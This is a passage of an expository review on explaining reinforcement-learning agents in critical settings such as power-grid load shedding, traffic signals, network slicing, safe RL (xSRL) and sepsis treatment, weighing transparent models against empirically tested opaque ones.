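When the voltage in a power grid stays too low after a fault, disconnecting some customers can prevent a wider blackout. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as standard practice among utilities, and researchers have trained agents to do it. Beechey and Şimşek cite two papers that apply SHAP to agents for emergency control. Operators have little time to read a chart during an emergency, so the main audience for these explanations is probably the engineers who approve the agent beforehand and investigate its decisions afterwards.

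Beechey and colleagues include this work in their criticism that applied studies often leave unclear what they are explaining. That ambiguity could matter a great deal for a power grid. If low voltage at one substation lowers the Q-value of disconnecting either of two districts by 40, the voltage reading gets a score of −40 for both actions. That score doesn't explain the choice between them, so it wouldn't help an operator tell one district why it lost power.

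The same criticism applies to SHAP studies of traffic-signal agents, which decide when each direction gets a green light. The audience is mainly traffic engineers. A bad decision usually only delays drivers, because separate safety equipment normally prevents conflicting green lights whatever the software outputs. Engineers could still use relevance scores to find out that an agent is not using a detector it should.

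In telecoms, network slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, so that emergency calls, for example, keep working when many people are watching videos. An agent decides how much capacity each slice gets. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) survey explanations for such agents in *Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN*. They say that opaque decisions raise concerns about trust, accountability and deployment, and they divide the methods into post-hoc explanations, symbolic descriptions of the agent's behaviour, and systems that let people steer it. They also discuss benchmarks and experimental testbeds, and list scalability and changing traffic patterns among the open problems. A network operator would want to know why one slice lost capacity to another, so feature-relevance scores for the difference between two allocations would be more useful than scores for the value of one.

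### Explaining risk as well as reward

Operators in critical settings often want to know how dangerous an action is, which a score for a single feature doesn't show. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates each action's expected task reward and its expected penalty for breaking safety rules, such as hitting a wall. It adds both estimates to a graph that summarises the policy, where each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action that leads from one group to another. If an agent has a separate safety policy, the graph also labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision.

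In a test of xSRL, 270 people evaluated simulated agents that had to reach a goal without collisions while an attacker interfered with their actions. Only some agents had a safety mechanism. Participants saw the two estimates alone, the graph alone, or the complete xSRL explanation. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed, and then chose the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for three safety mechanisms.

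| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

These results only weakly support Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that combining the graph with the estimates is an advantage. The combination made no difference for the unprotected agents, where a warning would matter most, and people chose the safer agent slightly more often with the graph alone. The 73.7% is also doubtful, because the paper's separate results for the three protected agents average 64.5%. If the lower number is correct, xSRL's lead for protected agents is larger than the table shows.

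The graphs were also not very faithful. They predicted an undisturbed agent's action 63.4% of the time, but a protected agent's action only about a third of the time. People still answered more questions correctly about the protected agents, perhaps because those agents behaved more as people expected.

Besides its use in explanation, the risk estimate can trigger a shield that replaces the agent's action with a safer one when the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. Developers can therefore fix a weakness without retraining the original policy, although the researchers have so far done this only in simulation.

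### Transparent models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use transparent models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Rudin also disputes that transparent models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as laboratory results. Cheng and colleagues likewise consider self-explaining models particularly valuable in healthcare and driving.

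Rudin's first argument works best against surrogates, which imitate the whole model. Shapley values instead measure an average over combinations of hidden features. They can measure it exactly, but that average is seldom what a doctor or controller needs to know.

Many researchers assume that more transparent models perform worse. Mehmeti and colleagues, for example, write that sophisticated models perform better but are harder to explain. They didn't compare their agent with a simple one, and their task hardly needs a neural network. An aircraft can stay at least about 5.7 miles from the zone's centre by flying to a point 6 miles to one side of it and then to the target, a rule that a controller could check in a moment.

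The sepsis benchmark also shows no trade-off. An optimal policy there is a table with one treatment per state, which Gross's network could at best equal. Gross defends the network by arguing that it can accept patients who match none of the states, and that an optimal table becomes impossible to calculate for much larger problems. Both points are reasonable, but the benchmark can't test whether the network would treat unfamiliar patients well.

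Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In the racing study by Verma and colleagues, the neural network was faster but the readable programs were more robust. In Pong, a decision tree exposed an agent's reliance on its opponent's paddle. In both tasks, the transparent policy received meaningful quantities, such as positions and speeds, as input. An agent that works from camera images needs another network to extract those quantities, and that network is usually opaque.

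A policy can also be easy to read but hard to understand. The AI Clinician is a table rather than a deep network, and anyone can look up its recommendation for each of its 750 states. Doctors still struggled with it because the states come from a comparison of more than 40 features, which nobody can do in their head. Replacing a network with a table or a tree therefore helps only if the result is small enough and uses concepts its users know.

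Other writers think that good evidence of performance can justify using an opaque system. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. The doctors in the 2023 dosing study seem to agree at least partly. They rated evidence from randomised trials as more important to their use of an AI system than observational evidence, and rated the explanations low for usefulness.

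Air traffic and power grids have detailed simulators, so developers can test an agent on thousands of rare emergencies without hurting anyone. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how people also assess Project Bluebird's agents under a regulated framework. Medicine has no simulator of comparable quality, and old records show only what happened after the treatments that doctors actually chose. Researchers therefore give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the agent would have done. Such patients are scarce. If doctors chose the agent's treatment 30% of the time in each four-hour period, they would agree with it for a whole day in 0.3⁶ (about 0.07%) of cases, or about 13 patients out of 18,000.

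Estimates from records can therefore be too optimistic. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a reinforcement-learning model that recommends when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The guide advises caution because the model's estimated effect on deaths was larger than expected, given that trials of this type of drug had found at most a small benefit (a relative risk of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04). It also notes that better timing could plausibly increase the benefit. A good average can also hide failures in the cases where doctors most need help. In the 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the AI's recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases.

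Testing also leaves a problem that *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An agent that treats patients better than doctors do must sometimes disagree with them. When it does, the doctor has to decide whether the advice is an improvement or a mistake, and a trial that shows a benefit on average can't settle that for one patient. Explanations are supposed to help with this decision, but the experiments with intensive-care doctors have not yet shown that relevance scores do.
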